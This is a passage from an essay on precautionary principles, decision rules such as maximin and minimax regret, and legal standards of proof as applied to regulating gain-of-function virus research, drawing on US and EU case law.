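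A rule may also sacrifice too much, most likely because it covers too many experiments. Restricting work on mouse-adapted viruses and vaccine strains loses some of the best-documented benefits of the research and removes little of the risk. This supports Garry's and Gronvall's complaints about broad definitions.

The risk itself may be very low. If dangerous research has less than a 0.02 percent chance per year of causing a pandemic, the $1 billion rule costs more than the losses it could prevent, even at certainty. Someone who accepts that Fouchier's calculation holds for all the laboratories concerned should reject almost any expensive rule.

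Cheap rules are much harder to oppose on these grounds. With the same illustrative risk of 0.1 percent, an accident-reporting system that cost $10 million per year and removed only 1 percent of the risk would break even at a probability of 10 percent. The objection's warning about a low bar becomes serious when the probability is tiny and the imagined loss is enormous, because the formula can then justify almost any rule.

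## Which precautionary principles support acting

The break-even formula requires a probability, and published estimates for a laboratory pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. Advocates of precaution think a government can act responsibly without choosing among them. The precautionary principle developed in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s, and the philosopher Steve Clarke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, reports at least 20 versions of it.

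Most precautionary principles combine a threat, a level of evidence and a response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the economist Alan Randall's template: if the evidence is stronger than E that an activity poses a threat worse than T, take a measure stronger than R. In Senator Romney's argument, the threat is another pandemic, the evidence is that nobody can rule out either origin, and the response is to control both laboratories and markets. The low-bar objection is that Romney requires too little evidence for the response he proposes.

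### From Rio to the worst case

The mildest well-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Critics call this trivial, because nobody openly demands complete certainty. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that opponents of regulation have often demanded it in practice, by pointing out that nobody had conclusively proved a link between a product and a disease.

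Principle 15 defeats the version of the low-bar objection in which a government must do nothing until the danger is proven. But it covers only cost-effective measures, so a critic can accept it and still reject a ban as too expensive.

SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* is more demanding. SEHN, an American environmental health network, published it after a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The statement requires people who want to carry out a risky activity to show that it is safe. They don't have to prove this with certainty, but the statement sets no other standard of proof.

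For virology, the effect of the Wingspread version depends almost entirely on what a government accepts as proof. By the rule of thumb that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier, showing that infections happen less than once in 10,000 laboratory-years takes 30,000 laboratory-years without one, or a thousand years for thirty laboratories. If a government accepted only accident records, the Wingspread version would amount to a ban. If it also accepted tests of equipment, training and quarantine, laboratories could meet the standard and would have a reason to collect the data on human error that the Gryphon team lacked.

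Toxicologists usually divide a dose that seems safe for animals by 100 before calling it safe for people, to allow for what they don't know. Fouchier also adjusted for factors nobody had measured, but his two adjustments each lowered the estimated risk 100-fold.

The strongest precautionary principles ignore benefits. Clarke quotes the declaration of a 1994 European conference on the seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is serious enough. Decision theorists have a more precise rule called maximin, short for "maximize the minimum," which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it selects the same option whether the chance of disaster is one half or one in a million.

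Maximin can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option has a value of either 7 or 6, and another has a value of either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong principle is "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Gain-of-function research might cause a pandemic, but banning it might leave the world without a vaccine during a natural pandemic. A principle that forbids any option that could lead to catastrophe therefore forbids both the research and the ban.

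People rarely notice this because they apply the principle to one option at a time. Clarke gives the example of Americans who avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By one estimate, the extra driving killed about 350 people in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew aboard the four hijacked planes.

Randall replies that Sunstein's objection assumes the risks of acting and of not acting are roughly equal. Past failures to regulate suggest that they usually aren't. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses all precaution, but it does not show which risk is greater for a particular set of experiments.

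The philosopher Stephen John argues that the two risks differ morally because a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. If a virus escapes from a government-funded laboratory, the government has helped to cause the deaths, whereas in a natural pandemic it has only failed to prevent some. This is a reasonable argument for ending grants for the most dangerous experiments, but a weaker one for banning private research. Families who lose someone to a natural virus may also not find the distinction persuasive.

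Sunstein supports a narrower rule, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. When the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities, he would let regulators try to eliminate the worst case, provided they first consider the burdens of doing so and whether the precaution creates a catastrophic risk of its own. For gain-of-function research, whether a restriction creates such a risk depends on how much the research helps against natural pandemics, which is disputed.

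### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006 by restricting it to decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. He thought the decision to buy insurance met them.

Maximin applies only when nobody knows the probabilities or any estimate is extremely insecure. Estimates for laboratory pandemics are insecure, but they have some value. Even the highest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby implies only about a 3 percent chance per year for 30 laboratories. Analysts also know roughly how often natural influenza pandemics occur.

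The people deciding must also care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. This condition fails for the altered viruses that manufacturers need to make flu vaccine. It comes closer to holding for the ferret experiments, especially if Evans is right that different experiments can serve the same values. A government that can get most of the benefit from safer experiments gives up little by refusing the dangerous ones.

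Maximin applies only if the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes and the option it selects has a tolerable worst case. A laboratory pandemic is clearly unacceptable, but a ban on gain-of-function research does not guarantee a tolerable outcome, because natural pandemics will continue. Climate change fits Gardiner's rule better, because precautions against it mainly waste money if the threat turns out to be exaggerated, whereas a ban on useful virology may lead to deaths.

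Suppose the worst cases, in deaths, are as follows.

| | A laboratory virus escapes | A natural pandemic occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | 50 million | 54 million |
| Ban the research | 0 | 60 million |

Maximin supports allowing the research, because the worst case is 54 million deaths if it is allowed and 60 million if it is banned. If the natural pandemic were only a third as deadly, the figures in the last column would be 18 and 20 million, and maximin would support the ban. Which policy maximin supports therefore depends on how deadly the natural pandemic is, even though the research is equally dangerous in both cases.

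The minimax regret rule avoids this problem by comparing each option with the best choice in hindsight. If the government allows the research and a virus escapes, a ban could have saved 50 million people. If it bans the research and a natural pandemic follows, allowing the research could have saved 6 million. The rule selects the ban because 6 million is the smaller regret, but it would select allowing the research if that could have saved more than 50 million. This rightly makes the disagreement about how many lives each choice could save, but the rule still ignores how likely each pandemic is.

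Gardiner's last condition is that the threat must be realistic. The escape of a dangerous virus meets this condition, since SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected people outside it. It is less clear that an altered bird flu could both spread easily among people and kill most of those it infects, because the evidence comes from ferrets.

Gardiner's rule therefore supports restricting, at most, a small group of experiments that have safer substitutes and little proven benefit. Some philosophers doubt that precaution has a single core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and rejects his attempt to rank principles from weak to strong.

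One can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for doing so. People may be unable to assign exact probabilities and decide as if the unfavorable ones were true, or they may know the probabilities and still care more about avoiding the worst outcome than an average would allow. Buchak thinks the second reason is the better foundation for precaution.

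In a simple version of her theory, a cautious person squares the probability of avoiding the worst case. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999, and squaring this gives about 0.998. The pandemic then gets a weight of about 2 in 1,000, twice its probability. This lowers the threshold for the $1 billion rule in the earlier example from 20 percent to about 10 percent. A cautious government can therefore act on weaker evidence than the formula requires, but it still needs some idea of the risk. If canceled research would make a natural pandemic worse, the same caution also gives extra weight to the additional deaths.

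### Consistency and proportionality

Steel answers the paralysis objection by adding a consistency test to the precautionary principle. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction, but a version of the principle is acceptable only if it does not forbid the precaution it recommends. To find such a version, a government sets a safety target and then uses the lowest level of evidence at which the principle is consistent.

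Suppose a government wants to avoid a pandemic that kills millions, and treats the mere possibility of one as enough evidence against a policy. A ban on gain-of-function research fails this test because it might let a natural virus kill millions more. So the government raises the standard of evidence and requires a known mechanism that has occurred before. Laboratory escapes meet this standard. The claim that stopping the ferret experiments would lead to millions of deaths probably does not, since reviewers found few clear benefits from such work. The government can then restrict those experiments without contradicting itself, but it can't extend the ban to vaccine strains, because the evidence that a shortage of flu vaccine would kill people is at least as good.

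Steel also requires the cheapest of the precautions that pass the consistency test. If better containment would reach the safety target, he would not support a ban that costs more. A weakness of this method is that its result depends heavily on the target. Two governments may agree on all the evidence, and one may still impose stricter rules because it chose a lower limit on acceptable deaths.

Steel uses history to argue for having a precautionary principle at all. He says governments have repeatedly reacted too late to real dangers, while supposed examples of excessive caution, such as an American warning label on saccharin products, were mostly mild and easy to reverse. Virology fits this pattern less well, since both pauses in gain-of-function research lasted far longer than planned.

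The philosopher Martin Peterson attacked the principle more generally in 2006, proving that it conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. In his version of the principle, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, we should prefer the one less likely to do so. One of his conditions is that a loss of ordinary benefits can exactly balance some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome. For example, a slightly safer laboratory that takes a year longer to develop a drug might be neither better nor worse than a faster one. But the principle requires us to prefer the safer laboratory however long the delay, so we can't accept both the principle and this condition.

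*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes three of Peterson's premises. One objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one exactly balances an amount of another. If so, a delay in drug research might never exactly balance a small change in the chance of mass death. Randall adds that Peterson assumes people can list and rank all the outcomes and compare how likely they are, but precautionary principles are for cases where they can't.

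The proof is a strong objection to any principle that gives safety absolute priority, because few people would accept unlimited delay for a tiny reduction in risk. It is a much weaker objection to the Rio Declaration's version or Steel's, which both take costs into account.

### Precaution in dual-use biology

In 2011, Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle for dual-use research. Under their principle, the scientific community must develop and follow precautions when there is serious and credible concern that legitimate work in the life sciences threatens human health or security, and the precautions must meet that concern. Because the duty falls on scientists, a legislator would need a further argument to justify making it law.

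Clarke found the principle too vague to apply. If it means only that serious risks call for serious remedies, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports that. It might instead be a reminder to include uncertain harms in the analysis, but Clarke saw no evidence that scientists were likely to ignore them. If it means that research must wait until every concern has been met, then the deaths that a delayed vaccine could have prevented are also a concern, and the principle again rules out both proceeding and waiting.

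The reminder may be more useful than Clarke allowed, because the US government commissioned its full assessment of the ferret experiments only after the 2014 pause, about three years after Fouchier announced his results. Clarke also warned that the word "dilemma" leads people to compare doing one experiment with banning it, when they could compare several ways to develop the same drug.

For the review during that pause, the National Institutes of Health asked the bioethicist Michael Selgelid for an ethical analysis. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, placed studies on a spectrum of acceptability rather than drawing a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. He considered a study more acceptable if it addressed an important question, if no safer study would be equally useful, and if an accident could be contained. He considered it less acceptable if it endangered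 people who were unlikely to benefit or be compensated. He would accept more risk for more important research.

Selgelid's framework gives funders a good way to compare proposals, but a law eventually has to draw the line that he avoids. He thought policy should reflect the public's values and attitude to risk as far as possible. On this view, the public should have a say in how much extra weight to give the worst case, which evidence about Wuhan cannot settle.

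### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defended a strong principle for a small class of dangers, those that could cause ruin. They defined ruin as an outcome with no recovery, such as the extinction of a species. The main suspected cause they discussed was genetically modified crops, which can spread beyond anyone's control. They did not apply the principle to small amounts of nuclear power, because the harm from an accident is local and well studied.

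Taleb and colleagues base their argument on repeated risks. A gambler who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything will probably survive one bet. The chance of ruin rises to 63 percent after 10,000 bets and 95 percent after 30,000, even though each bet looked reasonable when the gambler made it. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also treat the harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify taking the risk.

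Small laboratory risks add up with repetition. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year. At that rate, 30 laboratories would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one pandemic in about 333 years. A government that approves experiments one at a time might never notice this cumulative risk. But the chance approaches certainty only if the risk per experiment stays high enough. If safety improvements halved the total risk every year, a risk of 1 in 10,000 in the first year would add up to less than 2 in 10,000 over all time.

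A laboratory pandemic also seems unlikely to be ruin in this sense. COVID-19 and the influenza of 1918 were terrible, but humanity recovered from both. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's most extreme case, with more than a billion deaths, would leave most people alive. Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary risk management for a bounded harm, so anyone relying on the ruin argument has to show that an altered virus could threaten civilization or the species. Some future pathogen might, but the disputed influenza experiments are weak evidence that one will.

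If extinction is possible, treating it as an infinite loss creates another problem. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so a 1 percent chance of extinction appears no worse than one in a trillion. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, the danger of an extreme natural virus can make the expected loss from a ban infinite too. Taleb and colleagues respond to a similar point by saying that nature has survived its own variations for billions of years. But they also say that global travel now spreads diseases much further, which makes that record less reassuring. They also treat some risks as "practically of probability zero", which requires the kind of cut-off that an infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

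### Is one in a million enough?

A defender of the low-bar objection can reply that if a government may act without even odds, it has no obvious reason to stop lowering the threshold at 10 percent, or even at one in a million, and someone can imagine a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from almost anything.

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that one form of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle, is open to the same objection as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, even if God's existence is unlikely, because belief might bring an infinite reward. The standard reply is that a different god might punish Pascal's believers, so the same reasoning also favors disbelief. The catastrophe principle requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, but the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. For example,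 canceling an experiment because it might start a plague could prevent researchers from learning how to stop one.

Many philosophers therefore set a minimum standard of plausibility. David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Scientists can judge plausibility by asking whether a hypothesis is precise, fits what they already know and resembles earlier cases. A laboratory escape easily meets this standard. The claim that a canceled experiment would have been the only way to save humanity is much less plausible, unless somebody can name the mechanism.

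However, Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. A threat can be plausible and still almost impossible, so his test excludes idle speculation but sets no minimum probability. Fouchier could agree that an infected worker might start a pandemic and still put the chance below once in 33 billion years. It also matters who applies the test. The American executive order of May 2025 left institutions' biosafety committees to identify research that could have significant societal consequences. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) recommend several layers of review for this judgment and note that the earlier federal review board included a bioethicist.

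Under a de minimis rule (from the Latin for "about trifles"), regulators instead ignore any risk below a numerical cut-off, such as one in a million per year. This would stop anyone from winning an argument by inventing a larger disaster. Clarke calls choosing the number a "Goldilocks" problem. If the cut-off is too high, the principle misses the dangers it was meant to address, and if it is too low, every option again carries risks that regulators must consider.

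The result also depends on how regulators divide up the risk. Klotz calculates from the Gryphon draft that one laboratory working on transmissible bird flu has a 1 in 5.6 million chance per year of causing a pandemic. If the cut-off were one in a million, regulators who assessed each laboratory separately would ignore 30 such laboratories, even though their combined chance of about 1 in 187,000 is roughly five times the cut-off. Regulators would also have to apply the cut-off to the total risk, which analysts cannot estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

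Even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a pandemic can justify a cheap rule. If a rule lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in a million, it prevents an average of $10 million in losses per year. An accident-reporting system might cost less than that, while a broad research ban would almost certainly cost more. Not counting future generations, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to 0.008.

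However, the estimate needs evidence behind it. A one-in-a-million figure based on infection rates and models of spread may be badly wrong, but other people can check and improve it. If someone made the figure up, an opponent can make up an equal chance that the rule will cause a catastrophe, and the two cancel out.

### How much evidence each version needs

None of these principles requires even odds that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The closest is an older idea about liberty, that a government may restrict people only to prevent harm to others that is both severe and probable. If "probable" means more likely than not, this idea requires better than even odds of future harm. No published estimate puts the yearly chance of a laboratory pandemic anywhere near that, so on this reading a legislature could not regulate laboratories even if it were sure that one had caused COVID-19. Few people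 would accept the same standard for regulating nuclear reactors or dams.

Under the Rio, Resnik and Steel principles, the evidence needed depends on the measure. Inspections and accident reports can be justified when the odds that the research is dangerous are far below even. An expensive ban may need even odds or more, as the $2.5 billion rule did in the earlier example. The Wingspread version also supports acting at low odds, provided that researchers have to meet a safety standard that a good laboratory could reach.

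Better evidence about the Wuhan outbreak would not fix the problems with the strongest precautionary principles. Maximin without Gardiner's conditions recommends the same action whatever the odds. The 1994 declaration and the catastrophe principle would forbid both the research and a ban on it, even if investigators proved that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, because a ban could still end in catastrophe.

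## What standard of proof a law must meet

People who consider even odds too weak a basis for a law are often thinking of the standards of proof used in court. In most civil lawsuits, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A family suing the Wuhan Institute of Virology over a death from COVID-19 would lose if the judge thought a laboratory origin and a natural origin equally likely. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must meet the much higher standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

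Both standards make sense when we compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. Wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly refusing to compensate a victim, so the civil threshold is about one half. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

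These standards suit a court, which has to decide what particular people did and then rule for one side. A legislature that passes a safety rule blames nobody for the past, and it can choose among many measures, from requiring accident reports to imposing a ban. It also needs facts that bear on making a rule rather than on deciding one case, such as how often laboratory workers catch the viruses they study. *The Role of Non-Adjudicative Facts in Judicial Decisionmaking* calls these "legislative facts." A law that punished the Wuhan institute for the pandemic would be an exception, because its justification would depend entirely on what happened in 2019.

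### How American courts review statutes

U.S. courts usually apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic and safety laws, upholding a law if the legislature could have had some rational reason for passing it. The best-known statement of this test is in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). Congress had required cable television systems to get a local franchise but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that linked separately owned buildings to one satellite dish sued, arguing that the distinction was irrational. Even the Commission, which applied the law, could offer only a reason that a lower-court judge had suggested.

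The justices upheld the law and supplied possible reasons of their own, such as the risk of a local monopoly. They wrote that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." A challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for the law, including reasons the legislature never considered.

A statute against dangerous virus research would easily pass this test, because Congress could rationally suspect that such research might cause a pandemic even if COVID-19 had never happened.

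In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court used reasoning close to Senator Romney's to uphold Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria. The challengers argued that the drugs were about as risky when prescribed for other conditions. The majority answered that this might be true, but Tennessee might also be right that the risks were greater for gender dysphoria, and states have wide discretion when medical science is uncertain. Tennessee had at least written down its findings about the risks. The three dissenting justices thought the law classified people by sex and therefore required a much stronger justification.

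Courts also require a stronger justification when a law restricts a fundamental right. A ban on publishing the method for making a virus would restrict speech, so the government would need a very strong reason and a narrow rule. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution protects conducting the experiment.

### What is lawful and what is justified

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in the cable case but called the U.S. Supreme Court's test "tantamount to no review at all," since one can imagine facts that would support almost any law. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, stresses how much the test favors the government, which need not present any evidence, while its opponents must rule out every possible justification.

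The test is lenient because the justices think elected legislators should judge whether a law is wise. American courts would therefore allow a law supported by even odds, but citing the cable case doesn't show that the law is a good one, because a foolish law can also pass the test.

A rule can also be justified but unlawful. This happens most often with agencies, which have only the powers a legislature has given them.

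### Lead and benzene

The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in gasoline over about five years. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous at high doses, but people also took it in from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from cars. The additive manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

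In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule. They relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The judges in that case had allowed the government to act on an unproved theory that swallowing the fibers caused cancer, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

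As the D.C. Circuit pointed out, Congress had required stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. Before the EPA could set a national air-quality standard, which forced every state to make a cleanup plan, it had to find that the pollutant actually did harm. And before banning a fuel additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. A legislature could use both ideas in a law on virus research.

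Later evidence supported the EPA. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners added less lead to gasoline.

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposures caused leukemia, but OSHA had no direct evidence that 10 parts per million did. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and left it to industry to prove otherwise. Five justices rejected the new limit, though they disagreed about why. Justice Stevens's main opinion required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk, but only two other justices joined that part.

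OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, but the harm itself did not have to be more likely than not. Stevens thought a reasonable person might well call a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, while a 1 in a billion chance clearly was not. He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies that, over 45 years, 30 laboratories would give an average person about a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying in a laboratory pandemic. Klotz's calculation from the Gryphon draft implies about 1 in 320,000. Both figures fall between Stevens's two examples, and he was not considering a risk that could kill millions of people at once.

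Stevens's standard can block a rule that is worth its cost. In the earlier break-even example, someone who gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate a 7 percent chance of being right had reason to support a $1 billion rule. An agency with the same beliefs could not say that the risk was more likely than not to be that large.

The benzene decision delayed the stricter limit until 1987, when OSHA issued the limit of 1 part per million again after estimating the risk. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, who studied occupational disease, calculated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukemia.

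Congress and the courts have since changed how these cases apply. In 1977 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, which confirmed the precautionary reading. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The judges in the lead case deferred to the EPA, but they also thought its reading was correct, so their reasoning does not depend on deference.

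Agencies still have some freedom to act on poor data. The law firm Severson describes a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court let the FCC relax a limit on television ownership on fragmentary evidence, because the agency had made a reasonable prediction from the evidence it had. The same leniency could help an agency remove a safety rule.

### Europe and world trade

European Union law takes a middle position. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out to balance people's freedoms against the need to reduce risks to health and the environment. The Commission wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as scientists learned more.

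European judges applied the principle two years later in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban, but the Council, which represents the member governments, imposed one in 1998. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court did not require conclusive proof, but it ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture."

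The judges allowed the Council to disagree with its scientists if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. They noted that the scientists had no democratic mandate, so political institutions had to decide how much risk society should accept. That argument is a good reply to the virologists who wrote that decisions about oversight of their field should not be legislated. Under the same ruling, legislators who disagreed with the virologists' evidence would have to give reasons of at least equal scientific quality.

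A European rule on dangerous virus experiments would probably meet the Pfizer standard whatever caused COVID-19, because the SARS virus has already escaped from a laboratory and infected people outside it. It would be harder to decide whether the rule was proportionate.

Europeans can also sue because a rule is too weak. In 2007 judges annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, holding that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a pesticide's safety is normally enough to refuse approval. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that judges in such cases look for a quantitative threshold of risk, and that this is legally sound but misses part of precaution's purpose. Activists had less success with the weedkiller glyphosate. Defendants in a French criminal case invoked the precautionary principle to justify protesting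 against it in a shop (Paulini 2020, *Fact or Fiction*), but the EU's highest court found in 2019 that EU pesticide law was consistent with the principle.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers trade restrictions meant to protect people, animals or plants from disease and pests, such as a ban on importing live wild animals. These measures normally need sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7, quoted in Lang (2008), lets a country act provisionally on the information available, but the country must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

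In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the WTO's Appellate Body held that uncertainty alone does not trigger this exception for provisional measures. The evidence must be too thin for an adequate risk assessment. The ruling relies on something like Keynes's distinction between the probability of a claim and the weight of the evidence. When good evidence points in opposite directions, a country must assess the risk, although the Appellate Body had held in 1998 that it may rely on a respected minority of scientists. When there is hardly any evidence, the country may act provisionally. Governments can therefore act on the kind of even odds most open to the low-bar objection, provided they try to learn more. That condition may be hard to enforce, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since 2019.

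### Reasons for a higher bar

Legislators may have good reasons to demand more evidence than the courts require of them. One is a presumption in favor of liberty, which Stevens relied on in the cable case. He thought owners should generally be free to use an antenna as they liked on their own property, but that the government had more reason to regulate them once they sold signals to the neighbors. An escaped virus also affects people beyond the property where it was kept, and does them much more harm. The presumption is strong when scientists risk only their own health, but much weaker when they endanger people who never agreed to the risk and who have a claim to liberty too. A small risk to bystanders isn't always enough to justify a law, though, since driving also endangers them.

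A more specific concern is that a government that can stop an experiment because of what it might lead to could use the same power against research whose conclusions it dislikes. A law can reduce this danger by restricting methods and leaving scientists free to pursue any question. Rules on research with human subjects already do this, and few people think they have ended free inquiry. This safeguard is weaker when the forbidden method is the only way to answer the question, or when the law is so vague that officials can choose their targets.

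Critics who count lost freedom as a cost of the rule should not count it again by demanding stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a rule that cost $1 billion a year broke even at a 20 percent probability of danger. If we value the lost freedom at another $500 million a year, the threshold rises to 30 percent, which fully accounts for the loss.

Rules also tend to outlive the reasons for them. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. OSHA's emergency standards are similar, because the agency must issue a permanent standard within six months. But temporary rules can become permanent. The EU called its 1998 ban on virginiamycin an interim measure, but in 2006 it banned the use of any antibiotic to promote growth. That may have been the right decision, but it shows why a sunset clause should specify the evidence legislators need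 before they renew a rule. For laboratories, that evidence could include infections per laboratory-year.

Interest groups can also shape a rule to benefit themselves. A large institute may welcome an expensive license that its smaller rivals can't afford, and the European Commission worried that governments would use precaution as disguised protectionism. Weak evidence makes this easier, because nobody can show that the official reason is false. Other groups benefit when there is no rule. The judges in the lead case observed that the industry had refused for years to accept the evidence against its product, and virologists have a stake in funding for virology. A higher standard of proof restrains only the groups that want a rule, while published reasons and independent scientific advice, both of which mattered in the Pfizer case, make it harder for either side to mislead legislators.

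Critics also warn that dangerous work will move to less careful places, and better evidence of danger does not solve that problem. Funders can require foreign partners to meet the same safety standards. Legislators can adapt the Clean Air Act's rule on replacement additives by asking whether the work would be more dangerous where it moved.

The best argument for a higher bar is that legislators may overestimate danger, especially after a disaster. Suppose a rule is justified only if the probability of danger is at least 20 percent, but when legislators estimate that probability at 50 percent, the danger is real only 15 percent of the time. They should then reject the rule even though their estimate is above the threshold. If Steel is right that governments have usually reacted too late, however, the bar should be lower. Nobody has measured how accurately legislators judge biological risks.

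### Bans and conditions on public money

A ban applies to everyone, including scientists who pay for their own work, and the government enforces it with penalties. A condition on public money leaves scientists free to look for another funder. The low-bar objection rests on the premise that laws coerce people, which is much less true of a decision not to fund something. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turns down most of the grant applications it receives without showing that any of them would do harm. Even odds that an experiment is dangerous are a good reason for a funder to prefer a safer one of similar value.

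The law also treats funding differently. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that the government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternatives. In 2013 it limited that power by striking down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what the groups said outside the funded program. That case was about speech, but the distinction is useful for research too. Refusing to fund one experiment is easier to justify than cutting off a whole university because one of its laboratories did the experiment with private money.

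Losing public money can have almost the same effect as a ban, since few private funders will pay for a high-containment virology laboratory. Canceling a grant halfway through does more damage than refusing it at the start, because it may waste work already under way. Researchers may also find it hard to challenge a cancellation. In August 2025, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court indicated that lawsuits to recover canceled NIH grants probably belong in a special court for money claims against the government.

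An administration can impose funding conditions without a vote in Congress, so careless wording in them may get less scrutiny. Extending the 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research to privately funded laboratories would require a statute, which would need stronger evidence to justify it because it would restrict more people.

### What shifting the burden does at even odds

Under a "more likely than not" standard, the burden of proof determines the outcome when the odds are exactly even. An experiment goes ahead if the government has to show that it is dangerous, but stops if the scientists have to show that it is safe. Whoever has the burden, the experiment stops at a 55 percent chance of danger and goes ahead at 45 percent.

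Who has the burden of proof matters much more when the standard is strict. If the standard is 90 percent certainty and the government has the burden, it can stop an experiment only when the chance of danger is at least 90 percent. If the scientists have the burden, they can proceed only when that chance is at most 10 percent. At any probability in between, the side with the burden loses. OSHA's policy on carcinogens combined a reversed burden with a standard close to certainty, so it could justify strict limits with little evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA could not reverse the burden on its own authority, though Congress could and had done so for some toxic substances.

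The EU reverses the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, regulators may require a producer to prove the absence of danger only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reports that most experts do not think precaution by itself calls for a ban or a reversed burden. Hathcock, an official of a dietary supplement trade group, called proof of safety an impossible demand in *The Precautionary Principle* (2000). Producers cannot prove safety with certainty, but drug companies regularly meet a lower standard.

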